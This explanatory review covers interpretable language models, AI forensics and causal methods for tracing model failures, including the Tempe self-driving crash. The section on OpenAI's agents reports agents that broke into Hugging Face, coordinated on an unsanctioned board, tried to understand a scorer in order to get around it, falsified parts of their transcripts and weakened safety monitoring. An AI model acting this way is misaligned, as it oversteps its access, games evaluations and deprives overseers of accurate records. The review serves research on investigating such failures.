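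The researcher who produced these results changed Gao and colleagues' procedure slightly, setting deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had warned that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. In their early experiments, circuits had much more trouble passing a stricter version, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text.

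The replication traces the problem to the pruning method and does not assess whether sparse training is promising. But it leaves the 16-fold figure in doubt until someone repeats the comparison with a method that rejects unfaithful circuits. The explanation of bracket counting has more support than the size of its circuit alone would provide, because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests individual weights instead of circuits for particular tasks. An automated system based on a language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, then checks it on new data. By this test, 17–35% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in two sparse transformers, compared with 5–9% in two dense models. The test covers everything the models were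 trained to predict and doesn't require finding a circuit for a chosen task, so it is better evidence that sparse training itself helps. Still, at least 65% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no account that passed. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Splitting the output into concepts

Sparsity is only one approach. A survey by a different group, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sorts the designs into five families and gives the main drawback of each:

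- *Transparent functions*, such as additive models, can represent less and are harder to train efficiently.
- *Concept alignment*, the idea behind concept bottlenecks, may limit what the model can represent or require extra labels.
- *Separable representations* keep different kinds of information apart. The Backpack language model, for example, stores several fixed "senses" for each word and adds them up with weights that depend on the context. Keeping the parts separate without much supervision is difficult.
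- *Modules* let a router choose which parts of the network handle an input, but the routing complicates training.
- *Sparsity* can also complicate training and make the model less capable or less robust.

In the survey, a design is interpretable if its readable components are used to compute its output, so that changing them changes the output. This condition is weaker than requiring that people can follow the whole computation. Concept bottlenecks for images meet it even though an opaque network scores their concepts.

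In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, the largest model of this kind, with about 8 billion weights. Steerling-8B extends the concept bottleneck from image classification to general text. Since no suitable list of concepts existed, they used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and discarded or merged groups until 33,732 labels remained. A smaller model then marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text. Nearly all the labels are topics, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and about 80 describe tone.

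People could recognise many but not all of these concepts. In a test of 100 concepts, participants saw only the words most typical of each. Their ratings indicated a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, raters scored names without knowing where they came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50.

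In Steerling-8B, an opaque transformer turns the text into a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Each concept has a direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers. The part k is a weighted sum of the directions of named concepts, and u is the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. Because the output layer is linear, the score of any candidate token y divides in the same way, where w_y is the list of output weights for y:

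score(y) = k·w_y + u·w_y + ε·w_y

The first two terms divide exactly into one number per concept, much as an EBM's prediction divides into one number per curve. The division would be just as exact for badly chosen concepts, because ε is defined as h − k − u and absorbs any difference. Whether the parts are meaningful depends on training. Madsen and colleagues train the named concepts to match the labels and the unnamed ones to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out. They also penalise correlation between the two groups and randomly switch off the residual during training so that the model relies on it less.

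They report that concepts account for 0.876 of the output scores, as measured by this formula:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The unnamed concepts count as much as the named ones, so very different models can have the same share. With invented contributions to one token's score:

| | Named | Unnamed | Residual | Share through concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
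| Model B | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

An investigator could put most of model A's score into words but almost none of model B's, and can't tell from the figure of 0.876 which of them Steerling-8B resembles. One preliminary experiment suggests that the unnamed concepts matter a good deal. Compressing the table that stores their directions lowered the share from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the match between the named concepts and their labels stayed the same. Someone could try to name the unnamed concepts after training, but those names would be post-hoc explanations that need checking.

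Madsen and colleagues also tested a model without the residual, with about 1.5 billion weights in its transformer. Every prediction then had to go through the concepts, so the share rose to 1 by definition. The model's predictions became much worse. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning on which guessing scores 25%, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with the residual. This experiment comes closest to measuring how much accuracy a language model loses with a strict concept bottleneck, and Madsen and colleagues considered the loss large enough to keep the residual. The true loss may be larger, since the model could still use its unnamed concepts.

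### Whether the penalty grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues' main claim is that their concept module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models get larger. To test this, they trained two kinds of language model with and without the module. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, like Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64. They trained several sizes of each at four computing budgets and fitted curves to show how the lowest achievable loss falls as the budget rises. In the table below, the floor is the loss that the fitted curve approaches with unlimited data and model size.

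| Model | Fall in loss for ten times the compute | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no concepts | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Masked-token, no concepts | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Masked-token, with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues explain why the slopes for the models with concepts are probably too steep. Taken literally, the slopes imply that these models improve faster than the opaque ones and would eventually become more accurate, which the researchers don't claim. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but 4% in Steerling-8B. It is far too large for the smallest models and raises their loss, so larger models seem to improve quickly partly because the library takes up a smaller share of their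 weights.

The same bias could hide a growing penalty. If the penalty from the oversized library falls with scale while the penalty from using readable concepts rises, the total may look constant or even shrink. The intervals for the floors are wide enough to allow this. In the masked-token models with concepts, the floor could be anywhere from far below the opaque model's floor to within the opaque model's range.

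The curves being compared were fitted to compute budgets that span a factor of about 31 for the models with concepts and 17 for those without, much less than the three orders of magnitude that the paper describes its runs as covering. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets, and no comparable opaque model was trained on the same text, so the claim rests on extrapolation at the scale where it matters most.

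Steerling-8B also did somewhat worse than the extrapolations predicted. Its loss was 2.72, while the curve with a floor predicted 2.61 and a simpler one predicted about 2.25. The 0.11 gap from the first prediction means that the model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability than expected. The concepts may not be the reason, because Steerling-8B trained on a different mix of text, and for much of its training the program masked so many tokens that the model's scores on some tests fell. Madsen and colleagues later corrected the masking problem.

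They also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores in percent, before and after training to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
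| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say Steerling-8B's base model scores within about 10% of its peers on average, which is roughly right given the peers' average of 57.8. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores 26% below its peers' average, and its gap to LLaDA, which also fills in masked tokens, grows from 10 points to 21. These gaps don't measure how much accuracy is lost to interpretability, because the models also differ in data, computing power and tuning. Some of the gap could disappear if Steerling-8B were trained as much as its peers.

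The paper goes further and concludes that models become easier to understand as they grow. It bases this on four measures that all improved with compute: how well the model detects the labelled concepts, how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap, the share of the score that goes through concepts, and how well the words that a concept promotes match its name. An AI judge rated Steerling-8B 3.77 out of 5 on the last measure.

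The transformer that computes the concepts contains about 96% of the weights, and none of the four measures shows whether anyone can follow it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. By the definition used here for other models, Steerling-8B is an opaque model with a partly readable last step. This may explain why its interpretability appears to take so little extra compute. OpenAI's sparse models constrain every layer and need at least 100 times the compute. Steerling-8B mostly constrains how the final hidden state divides into parts, and the residual carries whatever the concepts miss.

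### What an investigator could see

Suppose a chatbot built on Steerling-8B recommends 50 mg of a drug when the right dose is 5 mg. An investigator could list how much each concept contributed to the score of "50" and compare this with the contributions to "5". They could also subtract one concept's contribution and calculate exactly how the score of "50" would change at that step. This method works for any output and doesn't require searching for a circuit. To find out which words in the prompt mattered, the investigator could replace them with masks, which the model has seen throughout its training. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages similar to its output.

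The list of concepts might still not explain the error. Most of the names are topics, and a topic such as pharmacology is present whether the dose is right or wrong. The unnamed concepts or the residual could have tipped the score towards "50". If a named concept tipped it instead, the investigator would know that the transformer had activated that concept, but not why.

The names also don't fully describe what the concepts do. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted "academic and commercial publishing" from the output scores, words about publishing became less likely, as intended, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. This happened because each concept's direction affects the score of every word in the vocabulary, including words unrelated to its name. The researchers had to block these side effects to suppress the concept cleanly.

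With a weight-sparse model, an investigator could hope to follow the error through every layer and learn which other questions would trigger it, as with the nested lists. But the sparse models that OpenAI trained only predict Python code, so none could recommend a dose. Even for simple tasks, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, so people would probably need other AI systems to help interpret them.

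## Reconstructing a failure from records

Before asking why a chatbot recommended 50 mg of a drug instead of 5, an investigator has to confirm that it did and establish what text it received, which model version answered, and what the surrounding software added or removed. This requires records, so an interpretable model offers little advantage if nobody kept them.

Researchers call this work AI forensics, a term that can also mean using AI in ordinary forensics. Baggili and Behzadan proposed the field in 2019. Schneider and Breitinger asked in 2023 how to tell whether an AI system caused an event and what triggered it. In 2026, Gruber and Hilgert catalogued the traces that the autonomous agent OpenClaw leaves. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that such studies describe parts of a single process, and that what investigators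 can do depends first on what evidence they can access.

### The order of work

The process has four steps:

1. *Collect.* The investigator copies everything that might bear on the incident, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
2. *Preserve.* The investigator keeps the copies in a state that others can check. For a file, this means computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and recording everyone who handles it.
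3. *Analyse.* The investigator works out what happened and tests possible causes. Someone may have tampered with the training data, hidden malicious instructions in a document the system reads, or replaced the model. It is also possible that nobody attacked the system and it did harm while working as built.
4. *Report.* The investigator states each finding with its limits and a level of confidence, in terms that a court or regulator can follow.

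For a system built on a language model, the most important short-lived record is the assembled prompt. This is the full text the model received, which can include the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and documents from a retrieval store, a collection that the software searches for relevant material. The user typed only part of it and usually never sees the rest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear:

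| Evidence, shortest-lived first | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Activations in the processor's memory | Later computation overwrites them, sometimes within the same request |
| Assembled prompt | Disappears with the request unless the software logs it |
| Network traffic and calls to other software | Disappears unless someone was already capturing it |
| Working memory of the host computer | Recoverable in principle, but current tools struggle to interpret it |
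| Logs of requests and responses | Usually recoverable if someone had turned logging on |
| Retrieval store | Changes as people add, edit and remove documents |
| Records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory | Recoverable if the software kept them |
| Weights and training checkpoints | Stable, but usually only the developer has them |
| Training data and its history | The most stable, and often the hardest to obtain |

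An investigator who has the model's weights and the exact text it processed, including its reply, can recompute the activations almost exactly by running that text through the network again. This can't be done without the assembled prompt, so losing the prompt is a more serious problem than losing the activations.

The table also shows why the first people to notice a failure are often badly placed to explain it. The evidence that would best reveal the origin of the behaviour, such as the weights and training data, lasts for years but usually stays with the developer. Evidence closest to the event is lost within moments unless someone has arranged beforehand to save it. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, which helps preserve the evidence listed in the middle of the table. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal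 for insuring AI agents, that without good records an insurer may have little more than the customer's account of what went wrong.

Preserving the model is also a problem when the investigator doesn't hold it. The provider may update or withdraw it without notice, so the model the investigator examines may not be the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped and checkable link between an output and the exact model, settings and retrieval store that produced it. There is no established way to provide such a link yet.

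### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- *White-box access* covers the weights, the training data and the way the developer trained the model. Usually only the developer has it.
- *Grey-box access* covers the logs, prompts, retrieval store and records of an agent's actions, but not the weights or training data. A company that deploys another company's model typically has this level, which is the most common in practice.
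- *Black-box access* covers only inputs, outputs and what an outsider can observe, such as response times. A regulator who arrives after the event often starts here.

Real investigations rarely fit one level of access exactly. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the developer's instructions. Even white-box access doesn't make an opaque model understandable.

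Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent an incident to show how access affects an investigation. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the data used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), planted a false entry in the retrieval store, or inserted malicious instructions into the prompt. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on transactions.

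| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
| Financial firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, retrieval store, records of transaction checks | The suspect retrieval entry does not reproduce the steering by itself, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
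| Regulator (black-box) | Transcripts, reported version numbers, tests on a substitute model | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

The firm's finding is useful because it rules out possible causes, but its reliability depends on how many times the firm ran the test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If the retrieval entry alone causes the steering in only 2% of conversations, a firm that repeats the conversation 100 times still has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no steering. With 300 repetitions, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

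Trout and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for deciding whether an error came from the underlying model or the software around it. An investigator can rerun the prompt on the model alone, then check the fine-tuning data, the retrieved documents and the developer's instructions. This process requires detailed logs, and Trout and colleagues expect few insurance claims to be large enough to justify the effort.

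The provider's "high" confidence deserves more caution. It rests on training data attribution, which estimates which training examples made a model behave as it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe such methods as often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and difficult for others to reproduce in large models, and they advise treating the results as indicators. The provider may also be at fault, and neither the firm nor the regulator can repeat its analysis. The three confidence levels come from an invented example, and nobody has yet tested the proposed workflow on a collection of real investigations. The example supports the narrower conclusion that each additional kind of access lets an investigator test causes they could not test before.

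### When more records would not help

The regulator and the provider in this example are uncertain for different reasons. The regulator lacks the original model and its data, and could be much more certain with them. The provider has both, but is still unsure because it is hard to work out how the examples changed an opaque network.

Some questions about a failure go unanswered because evidence is missing, and an investigator with every record and full access could answer them. Others would remain unanswered even then because nobody can follow the model's computation. An interpretable model removes only this second obstacle, opacity. For instance, if a hospital had overwritten a pneumonia patient's entries, the curves of its additive model would not show whether the form had listed asthma.

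Interpretable models can make good records easier to keep. A hospital would have to choose to store each term's contribution alongside every score, but anyone could then read that record years later. A stored list of a neural network's activations would be just as complete but would explain much less.

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, map where each obstacle tends to arise. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from planning and data collection to use, and list the traces that each stage leaves. They then judge whether existing forensic techniques can use those traces to answer typical questions. Some of their ratings are:

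| Question | Can existing techniques answer it? |
|---|---|
| What actions did the AI system perform? | Yes |
| When did abnormal behaviour first appear? | Yes |
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Yes |
| What state was the training data in when the developer acquired it? | With adaptation |
| How did the data affect the resulting model? | No, this needs new techniques |
| Which user input led to which action? | No, this needs new techniques |
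| What is the model's purpose, and what can it do? | No, this needs new techniques |

The difficult questions are those about the model itself. Staeves and colleagues considered explainable AI, the field that develops post-hoc explanations, but concluded that its methods "have not yet been evaluated for their forensic value". Most of these methods need valid input data, which an investigator may not have. Their results also lack measured uncertainty, which would make them hard to defend in court. The explanations may still be correct, but nobody has established how often they are correct under the conditions of an investigation.

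They advise investigators to begin with ordinary documents, such as audit results and version histories, and to turn to the model only as a last resort. Trout and colleagues likewise think investigators are unlikely to be able to rely on tools for examining a model's internal workings soon. Researchers disagree about how reliable these tools are, and providers have commercial and security reasons to refuse the access the tools require.

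The ratings depend on judgement, and Staeves and colleagues tried their model on only one real investigation, into a fatal crash. The investigators explained a great deal about the crash without examining a neural network's weights.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed account of the causes in November 2019, though people sometimes still wrongly cite the crash as an AI failure that nobody can explain.

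The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then changed its classification of her again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
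| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Wrong labels alone need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian. The way the software predicted paths made them far more dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted by default that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It had no similar default for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

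The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second, as it was designed to do whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up too sharply. Uber told investigators that it had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the pause, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

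The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22 metres left. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, which here is roughly 8.4 m/s². That is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police found the car could achieve on that road. Brakes take time to build up force, so immediate full braking might not have stopped the car in time, but it would have greatly reduced its speed. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

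Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when the British centre Thatcham Research staged a similar crossing on a closed track, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

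The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

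The timeline came mainly from data that Uber's system recorded. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the classifications and predictions and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. Volvo's recorders let investigators independently check the car's motion, but not the classifications. Cameras in the car and phone records established what the operator was doing.

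Staeves and colleagues counted 30 kinds of AI-related evidence in the investigation's public files. They classified 26 as company records, such as policies, technical documentation and audits, and the other four as records of the system in use. None came from the training data or the trained model. This level of access was close to that of a grey-box investigation with a cooperative company.

The investigation did not explain why the software's label for the woman changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. One passage of the NTSB report says the software did not label her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Other passages show that the software could recognise pedestrians in such places but did not predict that they would cross, and attribute the misclassification to the difficulty of identifying objects. Neither explanation identifies what in the sensor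 data produced each label.

An interpretable classifier could have helped with that question. It might have shown that the shape of a person beside a bicycle resembled two different categories, which would have helped engineers choose other scenes to test. It wouldn't have changed the findings about the operator, the disabled Volvo system or the braking pause. People at Uber could already read the tracking and braking rules, because people had written them. The risk was also foreseeable, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing away from a crosswalk.

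After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and removed the braking pause. At the NTSB's request, it ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result supports the explanation, but Uber ran the test itself, and the new version contained many other changes. Because the new version classified her correctly, the rerun doesn't show what effect keeping the history would have had with the original labels. Rerunning the old software with only the tracking rule changed would have shown this, without anyone having to understand the classifier.

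### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

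The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They could use these to reconstruct the order of events and how the agents divided up the work. Records alone were enough for most of this, as they were for the timeline of the Tempe crash.

The conclusion about motive is more cautious. METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an effort to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Other findings fit this reading. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found another way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Stolen answers would therefore have helped them little, while details of the scorer could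 have helped them get around the check.

The conclusion is well supported, but several things could still make it wrong or incomplete:

- The datasets lacked a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity.
- Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although every alteration it found was small.
- The transcripts were too long and numerous for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
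- The evidence about motive includes what the agents wrote about their own reasons, which may not match the computation that produced their actions.

Better records could fix the first two problems, especially if the developer keeps copies that the agents cannot alter. More time or better tools would help with the third. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a more comprehensive set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. But even with a complete, unaltered transcript, investigators could not establish whether the written reasons were the real ones, because that depends on the opaque computation that produced the text.

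The terms of the investigation also affect how far readers can rely on it. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information before publication. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledged that it had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stood by its findings.

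An interpretable model would have made little difference to the account of who did what. It could have helped with motive, by letting investigators check whether information about the scorer drove the decision to attack. But nobody has built an interpretable model that can carry out tasks like these.

The investigation also did not establish what in training made the agents behave this way, because earlier incidents during training were outside its scope. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the evaluators have since called for independent investigations of the root causes, which would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

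In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two more cases and had no satisfying explanation for them. In both, agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring. OpenAI has white-box access to its own models, so the obstacle cannot be a lack of access, but it might be gaps in the records.

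## Finding the cause inside an opaque network

An investigator who has a network's weights and the exact text it processed can repeat a failed run and read every number in it. But if a chatbot recommended 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg, the investigator still has to find which of billions of multiplications led to the wrong dose, when most of them might have looked much the same for the right one.

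To do this, researchers change one part of the computation, let everything after it run as usual, and see how the output changes. That change is the part's causal effect:

effect of a part = output of the normal run − output with the part at another value

Suppose the chatbot's score for "50" is 3.0 higher than its score for "5". If changing a group of neurons shrinks this lead to 0.5, the group's effect on the lead is 2.5. The investigator chooses what counts as a part of the network and what value to give it, and both choices affect the measured effect.

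### Switching a part off

In an ablation, the investigator records the output, fixes the chosen neurons at replacement values, lets the later layers recompute, and records the output again. Each replacement can be zero, the neuron's average value over many texts, or its value on some other text.

These replacements can give very different results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model for each of ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it. Giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 from question to question. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, but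 Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular city. An investigator who had only set the neurons to zero might have concluded that they stored facts about specific capitals.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can also be a stronger intervention than it looks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how language models judge statements true or false, using pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single fact. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Fixing it at 2.5, halfway between, removes its information about which statement the model received. Fixing it at 1 while the model reads the true statement substitutes the opposite information. Fixing it at 0 goes further, to −1.67 on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value and −1 is a full swap.

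### Copying a value from another run

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a run chosen for comparison:

1. The investigator picks two prompts that differ in the respect under study.
2. They run the model on the first and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
3. They run it on the second, overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values, and let the later layers continue.
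4. If the output moves towards the first prompt's answer, the copied values carried at least part of what made the answers differ.

Yavuz used questions that a model has to answer in two steps. One leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from there to the final answer, Scar. In three models with between one and two billion weights, Yavuz recorded the values of 12 neurons during the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied them into the run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, each with its own 12 neurons, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect.

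Patching can show which answer the network shifts toward, as well as whether it stops favoring the right one. The copied values raised the intermediate answer's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's score by 3.7. However, values copied from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, about 85–92% in the median case, with wide uncertainty. Some of the effect was therefore general disruption, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer.

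### Features that share neurons

Both methods need parts that mean something, and single neurons often don't. One likely reason is superposition, in which each feature has a direction, that is, a pattern of values across several neurons, so features can outnumber neurons. With two neurons, there is room for three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
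|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's row and adding the results. When only A is active, A reads as 1, but B and C each read as −0.5. A unit that ignores negative values can discard these false readings. When A and B are both active, each reads as only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel and every reading is zero, as if none were active. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

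Ablating neurons in this network gives confusing results. Fixing neuron 2 at zero makes B and C identical, so the effect cannot be attributed to either feature alone. Removing A's direction instead is also misleading, because when only B is active, it lowers the reading of B from 1 to 0.75. A then appears to matter even though it is absent.

Sparse training, as in OpenAI's small code models, addresses this problem by changing the model itself. For an existing model, researchers can train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. The investigator can then ablate or patch those features. They are more meaningful parts to work with, but they only approximate the model, which adds another possible source of error.

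### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links such features into a diagram of how the model reached one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons. Each replacement feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones, and only a few features are active at a time. For the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained up to 30 million.
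2. They run the model on one prompt and add correction terms wherever the replacement is wrong, so that its activations match the original's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each token to each other token.
3. Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the correction terms. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2. These contributions are the graph's arrows.
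4. They delete the features and arrows that contribute least to the output.
5. They change features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model had to complete the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features for producing that word's first letter, and they meet in features for producing "DAG".

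Deleting the weaker parts typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Without the correction terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. That test excluded tokens the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. The correction terms guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's on the prompt under study, but not that it computes that output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues report that changing features generally had the effects their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

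Freezing attention also limits the graph, which shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. For example, "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns through features.

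### Parts that can replace each other

Even with meaningful parts, changing one at a time can miss the cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. When the input is 1:

| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
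| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two parts of a network, A and B, can each reproduce an output perfectly on their own, removing just one has no effect, so an investigator who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Searching for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output leads to a different mistake. The search has two equally small answers, A and B, and each leaves out a part that the full model uses.

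A stricter test settles this case. A circuit must also predict the full model's output when an investigator changes a single part. If the input is 1 and the investigator sets A to 0, the full model still outputs 1, but the circuit made of A alone outputs 0. The circuit made of B alone fails in the same way when the investigator changes B, and only the circuit with both parts passes.

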